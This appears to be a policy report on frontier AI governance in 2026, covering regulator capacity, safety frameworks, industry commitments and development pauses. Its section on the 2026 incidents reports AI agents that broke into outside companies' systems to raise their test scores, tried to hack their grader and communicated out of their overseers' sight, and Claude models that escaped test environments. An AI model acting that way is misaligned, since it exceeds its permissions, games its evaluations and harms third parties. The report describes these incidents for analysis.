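The center has also lacked stable leadership. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that Arvind Raman would take over as acting director while also running the center's parent institute. By August, members of Congress were asking why the center had stopped publishing its evaluations. In October, Scale AI, rather than the center, published a test developed through a partnership between the two. *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (FedScoop, 2026) describes the test as a way to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry.

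Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear this arrangement could mute findings that embarrass AI companies, while others think closer ties to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Both could happen, so the center could gain resources while losing independence.

A third US body, the National Security Agency, has a role in testing. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to give the government up to 30 days with certain models before releasing them to selected "trusted partners". Participation is voluntary. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the order covers models with advanced hacking abilities, and that the agency's director sets the classified threshold and decides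 which models meet it. Outsiders therefore cannot catch a mistake. The paper proposes that federally funded research centers, which do not take money from the developers, assess the models first. This would take time, though the centers it suggests already have secure facilities and technical staff.

In August, the White House finalized its voluntary framework for testing frontier models but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

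| Body | What it can compel | Resources | Access to models | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Information, corrections, recalls | 125 staff (November 2025) | Can demand it | 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Documents, testimony | $383.6 million and 1,100 staff requested for fiscal 2026, for all its work | Only through investigations | Usually no fine for a first offence |
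| California | Published safety plans, incident reports | No dedicated testing body | None before release | $1 million per violation |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Assessment and registration of public services | No separate figure for AI | Before public launch | Can order a service suspended |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing | About $80 million a year | By agreement | None |
| CAISSI | Nothing | $10 million a year | By agreement | None |

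The EU AI Office is the only Western body in the table that can both demand access to a frontier model and punish its developer. Whether it can use that access well depends on its staff.

### Bidding for the same specialists

The AI Office's 125 staff were close to its target of 140, but they also handle matters such as robotics and AI for social benefit. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code of practice wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone and 200 working on the AI Act overall. The evaluator METR employs 30 people who work almost entirely on the dangers of AI agents, systems that act with limited supervision.

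Specialists who can test frontier models are scarce because the companies building those models want the same people. Gardhouse and colleagues compared base pay for senior technical jobs:

| Employer | Base pay |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–$109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000–$175,000 |
| METR | $200,000–$340,000 |
| Leading AI companies, European offices | $241,000–$422,000, sometimes more than $724,000 |

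The company figures come from salary websites and leave out shares, so the real gap is probably larger. Some specialists will accept lower pay to work for the public, but the office also loses candidates because Commission hiring is slow and managers face pressure to balance the number of staff from each member country. The EU's national authorities are recruiting from the same small group of specialists.

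The EU could easily afford to raise pay at the AI Office. Moving 50 specialists from the middle of the office's salary range to the middle of METR's would cost about $9.5 million a year, but the office has to follow the Commission's salary grades. CAISSI is limited by its budget instead. At METR's middle salary, its entire budget would pay for 37 people and leave nothing for computers.

Racing can weaken regulators even if no company lobbies against them. As a month's lead becomes more valuable, companies will pay more for people who can help them gain it, and public salaries fall further behind. A regulator can therefore lose capacity while its budget and legal powers stay the same.

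Computing power is another constraint. Thoroughly testing a frontier model takes a lot of it, and Gardhouse and colleagues found no clear plan for how the AI Office would get enough. Renting it from a commercial cloud provider could expose sensitive tests or details of a developer's model.

### How assessments score countries

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 31, 2026. It graded each country on 22 indicators, from S (highest) to D (lowest), and treated an S or A as a sign of relatively stable arrangements.

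| Indicator | Countries with an S or A |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Coordination between agencies and dedicated regulators | More than half |
| Safety research and risk modeling | Nearly half |
| Independent verification of compliance | More than 40% |
| Adversarial testing and safety audits | Fewer than 40% |
| Reporting of incidents and near misses | About one-quarter |
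| Limits on what deployed systems can do | About one-fifth |

Countries do better at writing standards than at work that needs specialists and equipment. High-income countries scored higher overall, particularly on safety research and evaluation.

The assessment can't show how much of the difference comes from money or staff, because it combines resources, organization and the willingness to govern in a single indicator. It also grades only the arrangements a government has made public, so a capable but secretive agency would score poorly. Its contributors included Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, which develop AI. It warns readers not to treat the grades as a ranking.

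*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* scores the whole set of official policies in each of China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU, tying each score to a particular provision. Some criteria ask whether the responsible bodies have the means to carry out their duties. Computing power and skilled workers provide context but add no points. A government could therefore score well for promising its regulator a budget and staff, even if it had not hired anyone. The paper acknowledges this limit and does not try to estimate how well enforcement works.

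Neither assessment measures what a frontier developer would most need to know, which is its chance of getting caught.

### Rules changed to keep up with rivals

The EU planned to apply its rules on "high-risk" AI, such as systems that screen job applicants, from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of a package meant to make European business more competitive. In June 2026 the EU's governments gave final approval, moving the dates to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

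Competitiveness was only part of the reason for the delay. Gardhouse and colleagues write that late technical standards were a key factor. Companies were waiting for those standards to learn how to comply, and many governments were still organizing the authorities that would check compliance. A shortage of capacity might have forced a delay even without foreign rivals.

The delay did not apply to frontier developers' duties. The same reform expanded the AI Office's power and workload by giving it authority over products that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. National authorities would otherwise have supervised these products.

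EU countries also compete with one another. The AI Act requires each member state to offer a "regulatory sandbox", a scheme in which companies test a product under official supervision before selling it. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) found that governments were moving early partly to attract AI businesses. Officials in different countries may interpret the Act differently, so a company could choose the most lenient country and then sell throughout the EU, which Ahern calls "sandbox arbitrage". The study used information from June 2025, before most schemes had opened, so it identifies the risk of a race to the bottom but did not observe one. Sandboxes can't relax the Act's legal requirements, which limits what a lenient country can offer.

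In 2023 President Joe Biden ordered companies training the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the US government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which gave up that legal power over frontier developers, and issued a new one focused on American leadership and removing barriers to AI development. The 30-day access in the 2026 order restores part of what the government lost, but only if developers agree.

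Trump and his allies have also tried to override state AI laws, arguing that a patchwork of rules would hold American companies back against China. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal funds from states whose laws the administration considers burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so overriding one still requires Congress or the courts.

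In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, were leading a draft bill that would override many state AI laws, make the federal testing center permanent and add safety provisions for frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Replacing several state rules with a federal one could make compliance cheaper and hold every American developer to the same rules. But if Congress overrode California's law before a federal agency could enforce a substitute, developers would face less oversight in the meantime.

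States have already adjusted their AI rules to one another. In 2025, New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximums to $1 million and $3 million. The changes spared companies from having to follow two very different laws, but did so by matching California's weaker penalty.

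### Would stronger oversight cost the United States its lead?

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* estimates that by mid-2026, leading Chinese models were about three to eight months behind the strongest American ones. Supporters of light regulation argue that with such a short lead, the United States could lose economic and military advantages, as well as its influence over how other countries use AI, if its rules slowed American developers while Chinese ones carried on. A comfortable lead also gives developers time to work on safety, which they might stop doing if a rival caught up.

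The argument applies most strongly to rules that slow research. A 30-day review before release equals between an eighth and a third of the lead, but the developer can keep working on its next model during that month. It loses a month of sales and user feedback, though not necessarily a month of progress. Chinese developers also face rules, including registration before a public launch.

The argument gives little reason not to hire more evaluators, since hiring them does not by itself delay anyone. Obernolte proposed an amendment to raise the authorized budget of the US center to $100 million a year, less than a tenth of one percent of the $109 billion that private investors put into American AI in 2024. He withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. The committee instead approved a bill authorizing $20 million a year and capping the number of technical experts the center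 could hire. Congress would still have to provide the money.

Weak agencies could endanger a country's lead in AI. A company would lose its advantage if a foreign government stole its best model, and an agency without experts can't tell whether the company's security is good enough. A serious accident could also lead to a hasty and much stricter law, or make customers abroad turn to a competitor. These dangers are plausible, but no one has measured how much a better agency would reduce them.

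The evidence is clearer that the government needs an expert agency to know how large the lead is. The estimate of three to eight months draws partly on work by the US testing center. Without the center, officials deciding how much delay the country could tolerate would have to rely more on the companies, which have an interest in the answer. OpenAI has itself asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

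### New proposals in Washington and London

The October commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (Federal News Network, 2026) urges the government to start rebuilding its AI expertise immediately. That month, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked the administration for mandatory federal safety standards and independent testing, according to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (CyberScoop, 2026).

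In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a more drastic bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also create a cabinet-level agency and pause advanced AI development until the agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

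Under the bill, companies could no longer keep building while a regulator struggled to hire. Like drug companies, they would have reason to support its budget and to press it for early approvals. The bill has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, and Trump has resisted calls for more oversight.

On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact". In 2027, Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a forum of major economies that includes the United States, China and the EU. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve purposes such as science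 and medicine while staying out of the hands of bad actors.

The compact could spread testing capacity to countries that lack it, since Burnham has offered them the AI Security Institute's expertise. The institute will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The compact's four aims do not include a limit on the speed of development or a penalty for developers that refuse an inspection. Even if every G20 member agreed to the aims, each government would need its own laws and inspectors to turn them into a common rule.

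Britain does not yet have such a law for its own institute. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on December 2 that the government would seek international agreement before introducing dedicated AI legislation, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. This order is defensible because most frontier developers do their research outside Britain. But Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Britain could require any company selling in the country to submit its models for testing.

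The latest budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, strengthening cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The government has not said how much of this will go to the institute. Burnham also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

The diplomacy will be difficult. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of Politico's reporting from December 4, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among the obstacles. In July 2026 China hosted the signing in Shanghai of an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, so governments that dislike Britain's terms may have another forum.

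## How AI companies have behaved under voluntary and binding rules

The Manchester Compact would join a series of safety promises that AI companies have made to governments since 2023. That July, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and nine more companies joined over the following year. The commitments included testing models for serious dangers before release, letting outsiders take part in the testing, and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

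### Promises made in 2023 and 2024

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues compared these promises with what the 16 companies had disclosed about their conduct. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was a little over half. Scores for protecting model weights averaged 17 percent, and 11 companies got zero. A company that guarded its weights well but kept its methods secret would also get zero, so the scores measure how far outsiders can check a promise, and only indirectly whether the company kept it. The study also has no scores from before July 2023, so it cannot show that the promises changed anything.

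A promise from the Seoul AI summit of May 2024 is a better test because it had a deadline. Sixteen companies, later joined by four more, agreed to publish a safety framework by February 2025, explaining how they would assess severe risks and when they would stop developing or releasing a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already had one. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published theirs in the last days before the deadline, which suggests the promise prompted them to publish. But METR counted only 12 companies with a framework in March 2025, and xAI's was a draft. xAI published the final version in August, about three months after its own deadline.

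Companies were less reliable about keeping promises that could delay a launch. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later, explaining that the early release was experimental. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. The Financial Times reported that month that OpenAI had cut testing time for some models from months to days, and that people involved blamed competition. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster. Both explanations could be true, since competition gives a company more reason to automate its tests.

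Companies also fell short on promises that required scarce resources. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a new team working on how to control AI far more capable than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received it. OpenAI dissolved the team that month, and one of its leaders, Jan Leike, resigned, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

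### Safety frameworks and what rivals do

A company can change its own voluntary safety framework at any time. The three leading American AI developers have all published versions of their frameworks that make some safeguards depend on what other companies do.

| Company | Version | How a rival's conduct could matter |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023 | No exception |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" |
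| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Adoption of the safeguards "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols" |
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Looser limits only in an extreme emergency, such as reckless development by a rogue state |
| Anthropic | October 2024 | If another developer nears a danger threshold without equivalent protection, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" |
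| Anthropic | February 2026 | No general promise to stop alone, but a delay if Anthropic leads the race and sees a significant risk of catastrophe |

Anthropic's exception widened with each version. In 2023 the company promised to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards fell behind. By February 2026 it had divided its plans into steps it would take alone and steps it thought the whole industry should take. It argued that if careful companies paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

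There is a reasonable case for such clauses. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous system, a second one may add little risk, so a company that holds back could lose sales without making anyone much safer. OpenAI also promised to confirm that the danger had changed, to announce any adjustment publicly and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Such a clause means that the least careful company can loosen everyone else's limits. A developer with one resembles the players in Han and colleagues' model that start out safe and then copy their rivals. Those players barely changed the outcome of a short race. In a longer race, the threat of being copied could discourage a rival from dropping a safeguard first, because the rival would gain no lasting lead.

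Safety frameworks have sometimes led AI companies to restrict their own models. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter security and tighter limits on biological weapons information to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold in the company's framework. Shortly before, however, Anthropic had narrowed the same security standard to exclude theft by employees who already had access to systems handling the model weights. The company's readiness to meet the standard influenced that change.

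### What employees say about the pressure

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter warning that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. Two years later, a much larger group of employees from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories petitioned for help in slowing down. They wrote in "Pacing the Frontier" that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks (quoted in Reece, 2026).

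By July 30, 2026, more than 1,100 frontier lab employees had signed an open letter calling for the ability to pace frontier AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). The signatories include Amodei, several of Anthropic's other founders and OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Leo Gao, a technical employee at OpenAI, wrote that people must coordinate a slowdown to survive.

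The petition is good evidence that many insiders, including some who set the pace of development, feel unable to slow down alone. It does not show what share of employees feel this way, because it counts only those who agreed. Signing also carried little risk at a company whose chief executive had signed. Critics made the familiar charge that the petition protected incumbents, and they also asked why an industry needed Washington to stop work it could stop itself.

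Anthropic had answered that question the month before by proposing a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI. It said that all the leading laboratories would have to take part and be able to prove that they had slowed. A report summarized by Fudan University likewise argued that a laboratory that halted alone would fall behind without achieving its wider safety aims. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, was unconvinced. He said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* that he thought Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to keep going at full speed.

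### The incidents of 2026

Companies had a new reason to worry by the time the petition appeared. During a test of hacking ability, AI agents built by OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the agents were trying to raise their test scores.

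Nobody had told the agents to attack these targets. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a swarm of them acted together, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. He acknowledged that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar, more capable swarm could take control of computers across the internet.

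In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI had for months trained models that could communicate through what amounted to a shared message board, and discovered this only after the break-in. In September the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began. That report is the most direct sign that haste contributed, although the executives may have dismissed the warnings because they didn't believe them.

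Like OpenAI, other companies had incidents during testing. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta disclosed one incident.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, the companies made new promises in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord is one page long, with a second page for signatures.

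It describes four layers of controls and audits for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover hacking, biological and chemical dangers, and the company must also keep its models from entering outside systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
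3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure the company acts on them.

The requirement about outside systems directly addresses the summer's incidents. The second and fourth layers make someone inside the company responsible for following up, which goes beyond the 2023 commitments' focus on testing. If OpenAI's board had received the warnings that its executives reportedly dismissed, it might have acted on them.

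Outside audits can provide a great deal of assurance or very little. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels, and they judged in January 2026 that the best existing practice reached only the lowest, where an auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and the top two levels were not yet feasible. Developers could also influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments.

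The Accord carries no penalties and creates no new legal requirements. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text leaves open turning the measures into law. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. Racing continued in Gan's model of the Accord because the text sets no limit on speed.

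Two months is too short to judge compliance with the Accord. Anthropic had promised on September 12, before the signing, to admit outside evaluators with roughly the same access as its employees, and METR later reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. The Accord therefore did not cause that change, though it may lead other signatories to copy it.

### OpenAI pauses and Anthropic waits

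OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face break-in forced the company to pause its own model training. He later said developers might have to control their pace so society could prepare for new capabilities. The pause was a costly response to an accident that had already happened, and Altman did not attribute it to any rule.

In early September Anthropic announced temporary changes to its pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who helped found the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) this was a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. He also thought serious preventive controls were still missing.

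On November 30 Amodei announced a longer delay of at least six weeks, which moved the pretraining of Anthropic's next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns general abilities from an enormous amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his two main reasons: to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how closely its behavior matches what its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if the work was not good enough by January.

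Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay postpones the arrival of dangerous AI by a median of only two to three days, or about 6 percent of the six weeks. Anthropic's researchers kept working during the delay, so the training run should start later but with better methods. The forecasters think their model slightly underestimates the effect.

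The forecasters expect more from another of Anthropic's measures. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the next one. Amodei wants a law to require 60 to 90 days. The table gives their median estimates if such a wait applied throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research.

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research arrives later by | Automation of nearly all white-collar work arrives later by |
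|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates for the longer wait are very uncertain. They assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. The AI Futures Project also favors pausing AI research as soon as possible, so it starts from the view that steps like these are too small.

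METR estimated in its review that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping. A gain that took twelve months at the old pace would now take six. Even if the delay pushed it back by the full six weeks, it would still take only seven and a half months.

Anthropic said it wanted the time to make the model safer, so the pause is best judged by how much the model's security and alignment improved, rather than by the delay itself. Outsiders cannot yet judge that improvement, and they cannot easily tell whether Anthropic gave much up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be so brazen that an employee would probably expose it.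 Evaluators with inside access could settle the question if they were free to publish their findings.

### How rivals have responded

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model predicts that rivals will slow down when one company convincingly does so, while Gan's predicts a partial response at best. So far rivals have responded mostly with statements. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, writes that Altman and Musk quickly backed Amodei's September call for a slower pace, that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious, and that the White House pushed back.

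That month, Altman said OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", but on the same day the company presented new products designed to make AI more independent. It was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wrote that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about six weeks during the autumn, but gave no source. If so, Anthropic may have lost little ground to its closest rival by delaying. As of December 5, five days after Anthropic's announcement, it was too early to say whether any company would follow.

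### What binding duties have changed

AI companies tried to influence laws before they took effect. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California bill that would have required outside audits and made developers liable for some catastrophic harms. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but in 2025 he signed a milder law that Anthropic endorsed.

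That law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, lets a state enforce frameworks that were once voluntary, because it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. They must also report on each new frontier model when they release it. A company like xAI could once miss its own deadline without legal consequences, but since January 2026 the law has required it to publish a framework.

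An early dispute exposed the law's main weakness, which is that a company can benefit from ambiguity in a framework it wrote itself. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied this, saying that the safeguards applied only if a model could also act on its own for long periods, and that the framework's wording had been ambiguous.

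A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore punishes a company for breaking a precise promise but allows it to replace that promise with a vague one. If a framework lets the company relax a safeguard when a competitor lacks it, doing so may comply with the framework.

California has learned less about accidents than the public might expect. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Most incidents the law covers involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, so the Hugging Face break-in, which hurt nobody, may have fallen outside the definition. If so, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed more about their hacking incidents than the law required. The office will publish its first annual summary of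 reports in 2027, without naming companies.

European law requires developers to tell the regulator more, but those that follow the code of practice do not have to publish everything they report to the AI Office. The public mainly gets a summary of the training data. The AI Office might therefore have persuaded a developer to improve a model without anyone else knowing. It has also had the power to fine these developers for only four months.

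The clearest change so far is in documentation. Explaining their safety practices used to be optional for developers and is now required, and they can no longer treat their own frameworks as statements of intent. Neither California's law nor the EU's required OpenAI's pause or Anthropic's delay, and neither limits how fast a company may develop more capable models.

### Other reasons for restraint

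If rules did not produce the restraint of 2026, the incidents are the most obvious explanation. In February Anthropic withdrew its general promise to stop unilaterally, but by September it was slowing down voluntarily. The federal government imposed no new duties in between, but the Hugging Face break-in occurred and evidence emerged that AI was speeding up its own development. If fear of another accident is the cause, the caution may fade, as fear did in ice hockey.

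Reputation among employees probably matters more in AI than in most industries because so few people can do the work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of a specific safety practice. He says he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies "almost without fail" then take more interest in the practice. This is a plausible way for competition to reward safety, and it gives companies a reason to publicize their restraint, as Anthropic did. But the evidence is Amodei's own account, which makes Anthropic look good. The practices that spread this way are also likely to be ones that candidates have heard of, and candidates might not notice if a company quietly shortened a test.

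Pressure from customers is a weaker explanation for the delay. Businesses have good reason to avoid an AI agent that might break into other companies' computers, so they could push a developer to control its products better. But they have little reason to ask it to postpone training a model they cannot yet buy.

Fear of lawsuits has changed some conduct. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI, and the company introduced parental controls the next month. The case also brought bad publicity, so the effect of the lawsuit is hard to separate from the effect of the coverage. Liability works best when there is an identifiable victim and a company that can afford to pay, and a catastrophe might leave neither. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as wanting regulation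 in addition to existing liability, and agrees.

Anthropic's stock market listing is mixed evidence of its willingness to slow down. The company began trading on November 19, after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. A company that owes its shareholders growth has more reason to hurry. In September, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objected that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the listing. The training delay was announced 11 days after trading began, when the company already had the money from the offering.

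Investors did not seem to mind the delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. A share price can move for many reasons on a single day, but the rise makes it hard to argue that the delay clearly hurt shareholders. Investors may have believed that better security justified a six-week delay, or that the delay would hardly affect sales.

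They may also have been thinking about Congress. Democrats will take control of both houses in January, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that their leaders have called for legislation on AI. Amodei made his announcement in an essay proposing what such a law should contain. He wants mandatory risk assessments, testing by government agencies or licensed organizations, evaluators inside companies, a limit on AI improving itself, and a power to block models whose safety has not kept up with their capabilities. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that Amodei wants states to remain free to go further than federal law in most areas.

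A company that expects a binding law gains by practicing for it early and by showing legislators that its proposals are workable. If Anthropic acted for these reasons, a binding rule would have influenced the company before the rule existed. Anticipation could also have had the opposite effect, as it did when truck buyers bought early to avoid tighter emission standards. A developer that expected a limit on training might have brought its next run forward to November.

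Karpf also objects that outside monitors cannot do the job Amodei wants unless a government backs them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks listen to those supervisors because the state can impose serious penalties. METR can tell the public that Anthropic is moving twice as fast as it was a year ago, but it cannot order the company to slow down.
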